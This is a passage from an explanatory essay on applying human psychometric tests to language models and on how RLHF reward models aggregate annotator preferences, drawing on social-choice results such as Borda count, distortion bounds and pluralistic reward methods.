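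They argue mainly that a person's trait level cannot cause that person's answers, because a cause has to vary along with its effect and the standard analysis treats each person's trait level as fixed. In their words, "a constant cannot be a cause". Differences in intelligence may explain why Einstein outscored John, but that explanation compares two people. To continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, Einstein reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Intelligence is not a further step in this process, and someone equally intelligent might solve the problem in a different way.

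A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. Platform shoes, for example, would let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Researchers would have to show that this is also true of a psychological trait, and a good fit to group data doesn't show it. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which the number of factors varied from person to person, yet an analysis with only one or two factors fit the group's data very well.

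Weinberger (2015) argued that if a trait causes anything, it must do so within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences* (2015), credited Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind trait models are. Whoever is right, a factor found across people doesn't by itself show that the trait operates inside any of them, let alone inside a language model.

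### What must match before scores can be compared

Comparing a model's score with people's scores requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both populations. In a definition from 1993, the statistician William Meredith put this as

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

where F is the distribution of answers. Among respondents with the same level of the trait, knowing which ones are human must not help anyone predict the answers.

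The items must form the same factors in both populations, with the same loadings (b in the item equation) and the same expected ratings at a given trait level (a). The full definition also requires the errors to have the same distribution. Suppose that for people X = 3 + 0.6 × trait, ignoring error. If models have the same loading but an a of 3.6, perhaps because their training makes them agreeable, a model with a trait level of 0 gets the same rating as a person with a level of 1. A researcher could still compare the gap between two models with the gap between two people. If the models' loading is 0.2, that comparison fails too, because a difference of 0.6 points represents one unit of the trait among people and three units among models.

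Researchers cannot estimate a factor loading from one model's answers to one questionnaire. They have to run one model many times or test many models, and these approaches capture different kinds of variation.

### Looking human by accident

Many studies skip these checks and compare average scores. In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) liken this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

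An average score can match people's for trivial reasons. Personality questionnaires usually include reversed items. On an extraversion scale, for example, agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score, so a rating of 4 counts as 2. If half the items are reversed, a model that gives every item the same rating c will score

(c + (6 − c)) / 2 = 3

whether it strongly agrees with everything or strongly disagrees. Random answers also average 3. In one large human sample, the average scores for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model could seem to have a typical human personality without its answers depending on the questions at all. Sühr and colleagues had observed this pattern in earlier work on models trained to follow instructions. It is the same tendency that leads models to agree that they are both extroverts and introverts.

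The researchers also tested whether questionnaire items have the same loadings in GPT-4 as in people. They gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and compared its answers with those of 470 people. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in the human data and 0.25 in GPT-4's, so the trait accounted for 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the item and 6 percent of the variance in GPT-4's. The researchers had to drop 18 other items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

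Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't measure a model's personality. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence because the human loading describes differences among 470 people, while GPT-4's describes differences among one model's repeated answers. A person who took the test 100 times might fail the same comparison, since Molenaar and Campbell found two to four factors, not five, in individuals' repeated answers. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and say they did it because nobody has defined a representative sample of models. They add that invariance also failed when they used personas to create variation.

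### One component across 45 questionnaires

Testing many models avoids this mismatch. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, by Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues, covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, emotion and well-being. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance and the second for 12 percent.

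The first component correlated with 32 of the 45 scores at more than 0.5 in absolute value. The correlation was about 0.95 for the empathy questionnaire, 0.94 for mindfulness and 0.93 for difficulty controlling emotions. These questionnaires are meant to measure different traits in people, but they ranked the models in nearly the same order or its reverse.

To find out what the order reflected, three raters who had not seen the models' answers judged the meaning of 289 items. Items that attribute an inner life to the respondent tended to correlate positively with the component (r = 0.23), and items that describe socially desirable qualities tended to correlate negatively (r = −0.39). So high-scoring models were more likely to claim feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to claim qualities that people admire. Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the "Pinocchio dimension". Scores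 ranged from −10.3 to 8.1, and models from the same company could be far apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5.

The models disagreed less when they answered as a human would, which supports this interpretation because they no longer had to claim or deny experiences of their own. The researchers built a second score from the original answers, giving more weight to items where disagreement shrank most. This score correlated at 0.86 with the component.

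The raters' judgments explained only 22 percent of the variation in how items related to the component, so the interpretation is incomplete. People also describe themselves favorably on questionnaires, so that part of the pattern isn't unique to models. But the designers of an empathy scale didn't have to allow for respondents who might deny having feelings. When one model scores higher than another on such a scale, the difference may mostly reflect how willing each is to talk as if it had an inner life, and reading it as a difference in human empathy would be a structure error.

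### Stable profiles and scales made for models

Others are more optimistic about personality tests for models. In 2025, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues gave two standard personality questionnaires to 18 models and used persona prompting to change the models' profiles. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites this work among studies showing that a model's profile stays broadly the same when it is retested, and that profiles differ recognizably between models.

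Researchers could use persona prompting to try to vary a personality trait within a single model. If a model told to be extraverted changes its answers to the extraversion items and few others, those items vary together within that model. Comparing different models cannot show this. However, a model that has learned how extraverts fill in questionnaires could give the same answers without behaving differently in other settings. The evidence on behavior is mixed. According to Lin's review, models' self-reported traits match the profiles that researchers assign to them and, to varying degrees, readers' impressions of the stories they write. But these self-reports mostly correlate weakly with the personality that users perceive when working with the models on tasks.

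Models' self-reports may fail to predict their behavior because the traits being measured are human ones. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The analysis counted each model as one unit however many times it answered. It produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and again when Contreras used only each model's average answers.

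The questionnaire was good by the usual internal standards, but its scores barely predicted behavior. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities, the correlation between self-report and rating averaged 0.09. The qualities were visible enough in the writing, since the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of AI judges. On the questionnaire, Claude Opus 4.6 scored as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

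Changing the traits therefore didn't solve the problem. The five factors capture real and repeatable differences in how models describe themselves, but what a model does is better evidence of how cautious it is.

### A human taxonomy as a definition of general AI

Ability tests don't depend on self-description. A model that correctly repeats a list of digits has shown that it can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of this kind to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

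The definition's list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarizes about a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The definition has ten domains based on the broad abilities, each worth 10 percent. It omits physical abilities and some sensory ones, such as touch and smell. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six omitted abilities.

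| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now out of date, but the reasoning behind the scores doesn't depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so the known components of human intelligence are the natural things to test. Testing them separately also reveals weaknesses that a model can otherwise work around. For example, a model that can't store new memories may compensate by using a very long prompt.

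Researchers separate the abilities on these scales by how scores correlate across people, and the same divisions may not exist in a model. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. A short digit test indicates how good a person's memory is in general because people who do well on it tend to do well on other memory tests, but a model's score on it might not predict its scores on the others.

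*CogBattery* (2026) compared correlations between tasks in 345 people and 54 models. On one set of five tasks, tasks that belong to the same human ability correlated more strongly than other tasks did among people, by 0.16 on average, but not among models (−0.02). The margin of error on the difference between people and models included zero, so the human grouping may still fit models.

The blog post *a bad definition of agi* objects that the test assumes an AGI will be a single self-contained unit, like a human mind. An AGI could instead consist of several parts that are unintelligent on their own. The test treats outside search tools as workarounds but allows a model to reason in writing before it answers, and the post finds no principled reason for the difference. The score can therefore depend on whether the unit of analysis is a model alone or a model with its tools.

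Defenders of the definition can reply that the taxonomy is only a checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a collection of tasks anyone can use to assess an AI, acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend reporting the scores for all ten domains. On this reading, the correlations among people only helped to draw up the list. A driving examiner's list of maneuvers is useful whether or not people who park well also merge well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a list fixed in advance also stops anyone from quietly dropping the domains in which a system does badly, but that evaluators still have considerable discretion over how to adapt the tests and combine the results.

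This reply works for the ten scores, because they come from testing the model itself and nobody is assigning a group's score to a member. It doesn't justify the paper's claims about how a system works, which a checklist can't support. Hendrycks and colleagues make such claims when they say that they investigate whether AI systems have "the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", and when they compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts.

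A checklist also doesn't determine how to combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a simple average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. If the total were the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), GPT-5 would get 0 instead of 57.

### Factors computed across models

Researchers can also ignore the human taxonomy and look for factors in models' benchmark scores. They usually find a large general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounts for 90 percent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In people, researchers usually attribute 40 to 60 percent to g. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*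 (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6 percent. The figure was only 39 percent in *CogBattery*, which uses tasks from psychology.

These percentages depend partly on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 75 percent of the variance with two tests, 60 percent with five and 55 percent with ten. The result also depends on which models are sampled. A sample that runs from small, old models to large, new ones will show a strong general factor because the newer models are better at nearly everything. In *CogBattery*, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Sühr and colleagues suggest that correlations among benchmarks may largely reflect how much computation went into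 training each model. If so, the general factor is better evidence of how companies build models than of how a model's abilities depend on one another.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that the general factor in models has nothing in common with human g. It presents this as a theorem, but only lists possible causes of the factor in models and asserts that none applies to people. According to Borsboom and colleagues, human g may also arise from many separate processes, so the lack of a single inner cause wouldn't distinguish models from people.

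The best known measure of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is close to the item equation:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives α<sub>b</sub>C<sub>m</sub> − α<sub>b</sub>D<sub>b</sub>, so α<sub>b</sub> corresponds to the loading b and −α<sub>b</sub>D<sub>b</sub> corresponds to a.

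Such an index is a reasonable way to track progress when no single benchmark covers every model. Applied to one model, it raises the same question as g does for one person. If a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark each have a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 73 percent on both. Another model might score 88 percent in mathematics and 58 percent in coding. Its average is also 73 percent, so a least-squares fit gives it the same capability of 1. Someone choosing a coding assistant would do better to compare the coding scores.

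A more detailed set of factors would separate these two models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), for example, distinguishes general language understanding from the comprehension of long documents. But these skills are also dimensions on which models differ, and may not be separate mechanisms in any one model.

Researchers can train a model on one skill and see whether its other skills improve, which is much harder to do cleanly with people. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions could raise its overall score, but they think it would be absurd to say this had raised its general intelligence. Even if the model's chemistry did not improve, skill in law and chemistry could still be correlated across models, as speed and accuracy are across typists.

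## Reward models that merge many annotators into one preference

Surveys and tests measure an already trained model, but averages over people can also enter during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping how a chatbot answers, annotators (people whose judgments of model outputs serve as training or test data) compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. Because many people contribute comparisons, it is unclear whose preference the score expresses.

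### From comparisons to one number

Each comparison records a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. The usual formula for such choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that each response has a utility u, a number for how much the chooser likes it:

P(a chosen over b) = e<sup>u(a)</sup> / (e<sup>u(a)</sup> + e<sup>u(b)</sup>) = σ(u(a) − u(b))

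Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two responses with equal utility each win half the time. When the utilities differ by 1, the better response wins 73 percent of the time, and when they differ by 3, it wins 95 percent of the time.

Developers don't know the utilities, so they look for rewards r that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They pool all the annotators' comparisons and minimize

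sum over all comparisons of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A neural network computes r, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen. Training then raises the average reward of the chatbot's responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the probability of each response y becomes proportional to

P<sub>original</sub>(y) × e<sup>t r(y)</sup>

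where t is larger when the penalty is weaker.

The Bradley–Terry formula has only one utility function, u, so fitting it to pooled comparisons treats them as the choices of one slightly erratic person. If 70 percent of choices favor one response, the fitted rewards are the same whether annotators disagree with one another or each one is inconsistent. A divided country and an inconsistent model can likewise give the same percentages. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider habit of treating annotators as interchangeable and settling their disagreements by majority vote or averaging.

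*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that pooled choices may not follow the formula even if every annotator follows it exactly. Suppose that half the annotators have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. A then beats B in 69 percent of pooled comparisons, B beats C in 69 percent, and A beats C in 74 percent. A single person who followed the formula and had the first two percentages would choose A over C 83 percent of the time, so no single set of rewards for A, B and C fits all three pooled percentages.

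### Why the rewards follow a Borda count

When no rewards fit, the method still returns the closest ones it can find. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over the other responses.

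The reason is fairly simple. If a response wins more often than its reward predicts, raising the reward a little improves the fit. At the best fit, therefore, every response a satisfies

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

The right side is the Borda count. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The result assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that each response's reward can take any value.

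Suppose that 60 percent of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7. C's average is 0.2. B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B. Solving the equation with A's reward set to 0 gives 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which imply these percentages:

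| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Prediction from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |

The predictions give each response the right average win rate, but all three are wrong for the individual pairs, and the first has the wrong majority.

B's lead of 0.31 is modest, but training can magnify it. If the original chatbot gives each response a third of the time, training raises B's share to 51 percent with t = 1 and to 95 percent with t = 10.

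B is a reasonable compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 percent put A last. But B wins only because the comparisons include C, which every annotator ranks below B. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. The outcome can also depend on how many versions of a response the comparisons include. With four versions of A that annotators find equally good, each version has an average win rate of 0.54 and B has 0.52, so A gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises easily with language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to responses that have many near neighbors, but someone has to decide how similar responses must be to count as neighbors.

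Developers often replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards, which can also change the winner. A then gets the highest reward because it wins both of its majority contests. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win.

Suppose that three equal groups rank the responses A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each response has an average win rate of 0.5, so the reward model gives all three the same reward, even though every annotator has a definite favorite. Like the hung jury, the group has no settled preference because its members' preferences conflict.

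### The reward as a typical annotator

The merged reward could describe a typical annotator, serve as a rule for collective choice, or represent the trained model's own values. The Borda result supports only the collective-choice interpretation.

The reward does not accurately describe a typical annotator in either example. In the example with a 60 percent majority, no annotator holds the merged ranking of B over A over C, so treating it as any annotator's view would be a level error. The description would be accurate if annotators agreed, as they may about whether a summary gets its facts right.

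Many economic models similarly replace all consumers with one "representative individual" whose choices match the consumers' combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, objected that people who each choose consistently may not do so as a group, as in the cyclic example. Kirman also pointed out that a representative who matches the group before a policy change may not match it afterwards, because the change can affect people differently. A reward model could become outdated in the same way if a chatbot's users changed.

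Kirman's most striking objection is that the representative can prefer one situation to another when every person represented prefers the reverse. This can't happen to a reward model that can give each response any reward, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate. But real reward models compute all their rewards from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues review proofs that such models can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. In an extreme case, a reward model that could respond only to length would favor longer answers if annotators usually did, even in a pair where all of them preferred the shorter one.

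### Averaging as a collective choice

A defender of pooling can accept that no annotator holds the merged preference, since it was never meant to describe an individual annotator. An election can also produce a ranking that no voter holds. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes this view, treating annotators as voters and responses as candidates.

The best-known argument for averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, suppose that each person's utilities describe consistent choices among gambles, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Then

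society's utility = a<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>N</sub>u<sub>N</sub> + b

so any social preference that meets these conditions is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change that person's choices, but it can change which option has the highest total. Equal weights make sense only if one unit of utility means the same for everyone. The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether the theorem had much to do with ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the standard objection, that the utilities may not measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply that the theorem does lead to a weighted sum of well-being if a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes can be extended to gambles.

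Even if Harsanyi's argument is right, it supports averaging utilities, whereas fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons averages win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two give the same ranking when annotators' departures from the average utility are random and follow the same distribution for every response. The rankings can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users are too wealthy to want information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the poorest 20 percent of users and −1 to the rest. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but a response that includes it loses 80 percent of comparisons with one that omits it.

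Averaging win rates can also favor an answer that few people like much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of people who want a summary:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest win rate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" partly for this reason and partly because companies train them to be cautious.

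Shirali and colleagues found a similar difference in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but the Borda count ranked the next most negative answer first, though it was the second or third choice of each political group. The Borda winner also changed when they altered how often each answer appeared in the comparisons. However, they calculated the utilities by applying a choice formula to each political group's answers, which treats the group as one person. The example shows how the two rules can differ on realistic data, but it doesn't show what the respondents wanted on average.

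If the merged reward is a collective choice, it also has a familiar weakness of elections: voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with a 60 percent majority, B wins if everyone is honest. If the majority claims to rank A over C over B, B's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive.

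### How much average utility pooling can lose

If average utility is the goal, researchers can calculate how far a training method might fall short of it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility after training

in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users could, on average, end up with half the utility they might have had. The analysis puts utilities between 0 and 1 and assumes that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with

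P(a chosen over b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b)))

The number β measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. With β = 5, a person chooses the one they like better 73 percent of the time if the gap is 0.2, and 99 percent if it is 1.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

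when there are many possible responses. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. If training can move the chatbot any distance from the original model, the distortion of pooled fitting is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4.

Suppose that 20 percent of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response, while the other 80 percent get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. With β = 5, the minority chooses A almost every time and the majority chooses against it 62 percent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly. The comparisons look as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08.

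The information disappears because the formula's curve flattens. A minority member has ten times as much at stake as a majority member but moves the win rate only four times as far from 50 percent.

Pooled fitting can produce much worse distortion when training has to keep the chatbot close to the original model. The fit is most accurate for the pairs of responses that annotators compare most often. If those pairs include a response that the original model almost never gives, the chatbot may in practice have to choose between two other responses whose rewards are badly wrong. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

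An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible guarantee, with or without that restriction. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than assigning rewards. It gives each of the three responses a third of the time in the cyclic example, and always gives A in the example with a 60 percent majority.

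Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't make it better for every population. Suppose the 60 percent majority gets a utility of 1 from A and 0.9 from B, and the minority gets 0 from A and 1 from B. If everyone reliably chooses their favorite, Nash learning still picks A, with an average utility of 0.6, while pooled fitting picks B, with 0.94. Distortion is a worst-case figure, so it doesn't estimate how much utility the users of any actual chatbot lose.

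The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes between pairs of models. Its top-ranked model may not be the one with the highest average utility for users.

Asking each annotator for a second comparison can recover some of the lost information. In the example with the 20 percent minority, if each person compared A with two other responses, 31 percent would choose A both times, compared with 25 percent if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. But the training method has to use the fact that both answers came from the same person, which neither pooled fitting nor Nash learning does.

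All of these calculations also assume that β is the same for everyone. If one annotator is more careful than another, the formula counts the careful annotator's consistency as strong preference. The formula is therefore a doubtful source of the comparable utilities that Harsanyi's argument requires.

### The trained model's own values

A reward model may reflect more than its annotators' choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared existing reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, and found systematic differences in the values they rewarded. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Some of a reward model's preferences therefore come from the text used to pretrain its underlying language model.

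What a chatbot favors can also differ from what its reward model scores highest. In the example with a 60 percent majority, suppose the original chatbot gives A 90 percent of the time and B and C 5 percent each. Training with t = 1 leaves A at 92 percent, even though B has the highest reward. Someone who inferred the chatbot's preferences from the reward model would wrongly conclude that it favors B, so researchers who want to know its preferences need to test the chatbot itself.

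### Rewards with a spread

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep some of the disagreement that a single number hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced each response's number with a distribution. One version gives every response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(a chosen over b) = Φ((μ<sub>a</sub> − μ<sub>b</sub>) / √(s<sub>a</sub>² + s<sub>b</sub>²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A response that some annotators love and others hate should get a large s.

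They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. They measured r², the share of the variation in utility that lies between responses rather than within the distribution for each one. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method detected that the combined data mixed two standards, although nothing in the data indicated which standard applied to each pair.

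The spread in scores also helped with safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and paired a harmful response to each with a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of the prompts. Another version of the method, which gives each response a set of possible scores with probabilities, did so for 32 percent when the researchers used its average scores. When they used a score near the bottom of each response's distribution, the figure fell to 13 percent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 percent either way, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

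The hidden difference in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method measures disagreement among people. The means and spreads can also be hard to separate. A gap of 1 between two means with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts an 84 percent win rate, and so does a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tries to solve this by adding rough quality labels, such as good, normal or bad, from other AI models.

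A distribution for each response also doesn't show which preferences the same people hold. In the example with a 60 percent majority, it could show that opinions of A vary widely, but not that the people who rank A last are the ones who rank B first.

### Several rewards instead of one

To keep preferences together, researchers can train several reward models and give each a weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, require that for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that favor a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is

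average over pairs of (weight favoring a − share of annotators preferring a)²

A single reward model has to put all its weight on one response in a pair, so when annotators split 60 to 40, its error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. Two reward models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce that error to zero. The paper proves that the number of models needed to bring the average error below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. In its experiments, small sets of reward models had lower error than the best possible single model.

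The method works without records of which annotator made which choice, so it can't always recover the opinions people hold. In the example with a 60 percent majority, only the true mix of rankings matches the percentages. But if half the annotators rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly. An equal mix of B over A over C and its reverse gives the same percentages, so the reward models could match the annotators on every pair while representing rankings that none of them holds.

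Developers also have to decide how to use the set. A chatbot could show several answers, combine them into a consensus statement, let each user pick a reward model, or choose one at random according to the weights. Random choice keeps the answers varied but doesn't match them to users. In the example, a user who prefers A gets it 60 percent of the time and a user who prefers B gets it 40 percent of the time, so 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of responses are the user's favorite, compared with 60 percent if the chatbot always answered A.

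### Rewards for each user

Personalized reward models try to match answers to users. Training a separate model for each person would take far too many comparisons, so a common method assumes that people differ in only a few ways. As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains, the method learns a small number K of shared reward functions and gives each annotator n a weight for each:

reward for annotator n = w<sub>n1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>n2</sub>V<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>nK</sub>V<sub>K</sub>

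If one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, a person who mostly wants short answers might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A few comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. This method needs a record of who made each choice, unlike the methods that use anonymous comparisons.

Current reward models are only moderately good at predicting individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this ability, and the best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76 percent accuracy in every subject area. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. One reward model with 7 billion parameters scored between 66 and 75 percent across three areas, while a version with 20 billion scored between 63 and 67 percent.

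A chatbot can also adapt to groups of users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type gets a utility of 1 from the response it prefers and 0 from the other, and the two types prefer different responses. Any chatbot that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, however it mixes the two responses, while one that knows each user's type can achieve 1.

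Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained several methods on the comparisons, and used other people's ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups. For each method, they found the group with the highest distortion, which they measured directly this time instead of using a theoretical worst case.

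| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Adapts to groups | 1.08 |
| Serves the four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| Same learning method without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The two methods that learned one mixture for everyone raised average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than serving the coffees at random would have. Adapting to groups avoided this, though its advantage over random service was small. The researchers chose the groups partly using a separate sample of the ratings, so groups chosen without that information might benefit less.

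### What one chatbot must still merge

In the example with a 60 percent majority, the methods lead to different results for users:

| Method | Response | Users' favorite | Users' last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fitting with strong training | B | 40% | 0% |
| Majority-vote labels or Nash learning | A | 60% | 40% |
| Random choice between two weighted rewards | A 60%, B 40% | 52% | 24% |
| Perfect personalization | each user's favorite | 100% | 0% |

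The last two columns show how often users get their favorite response and their last choice. Without personalization, no method does best on both. Always answering A gives the most people their favorite, and always answering B gives nobody their last choice. We can't decide which of these matters more by collecting better data about annotators.

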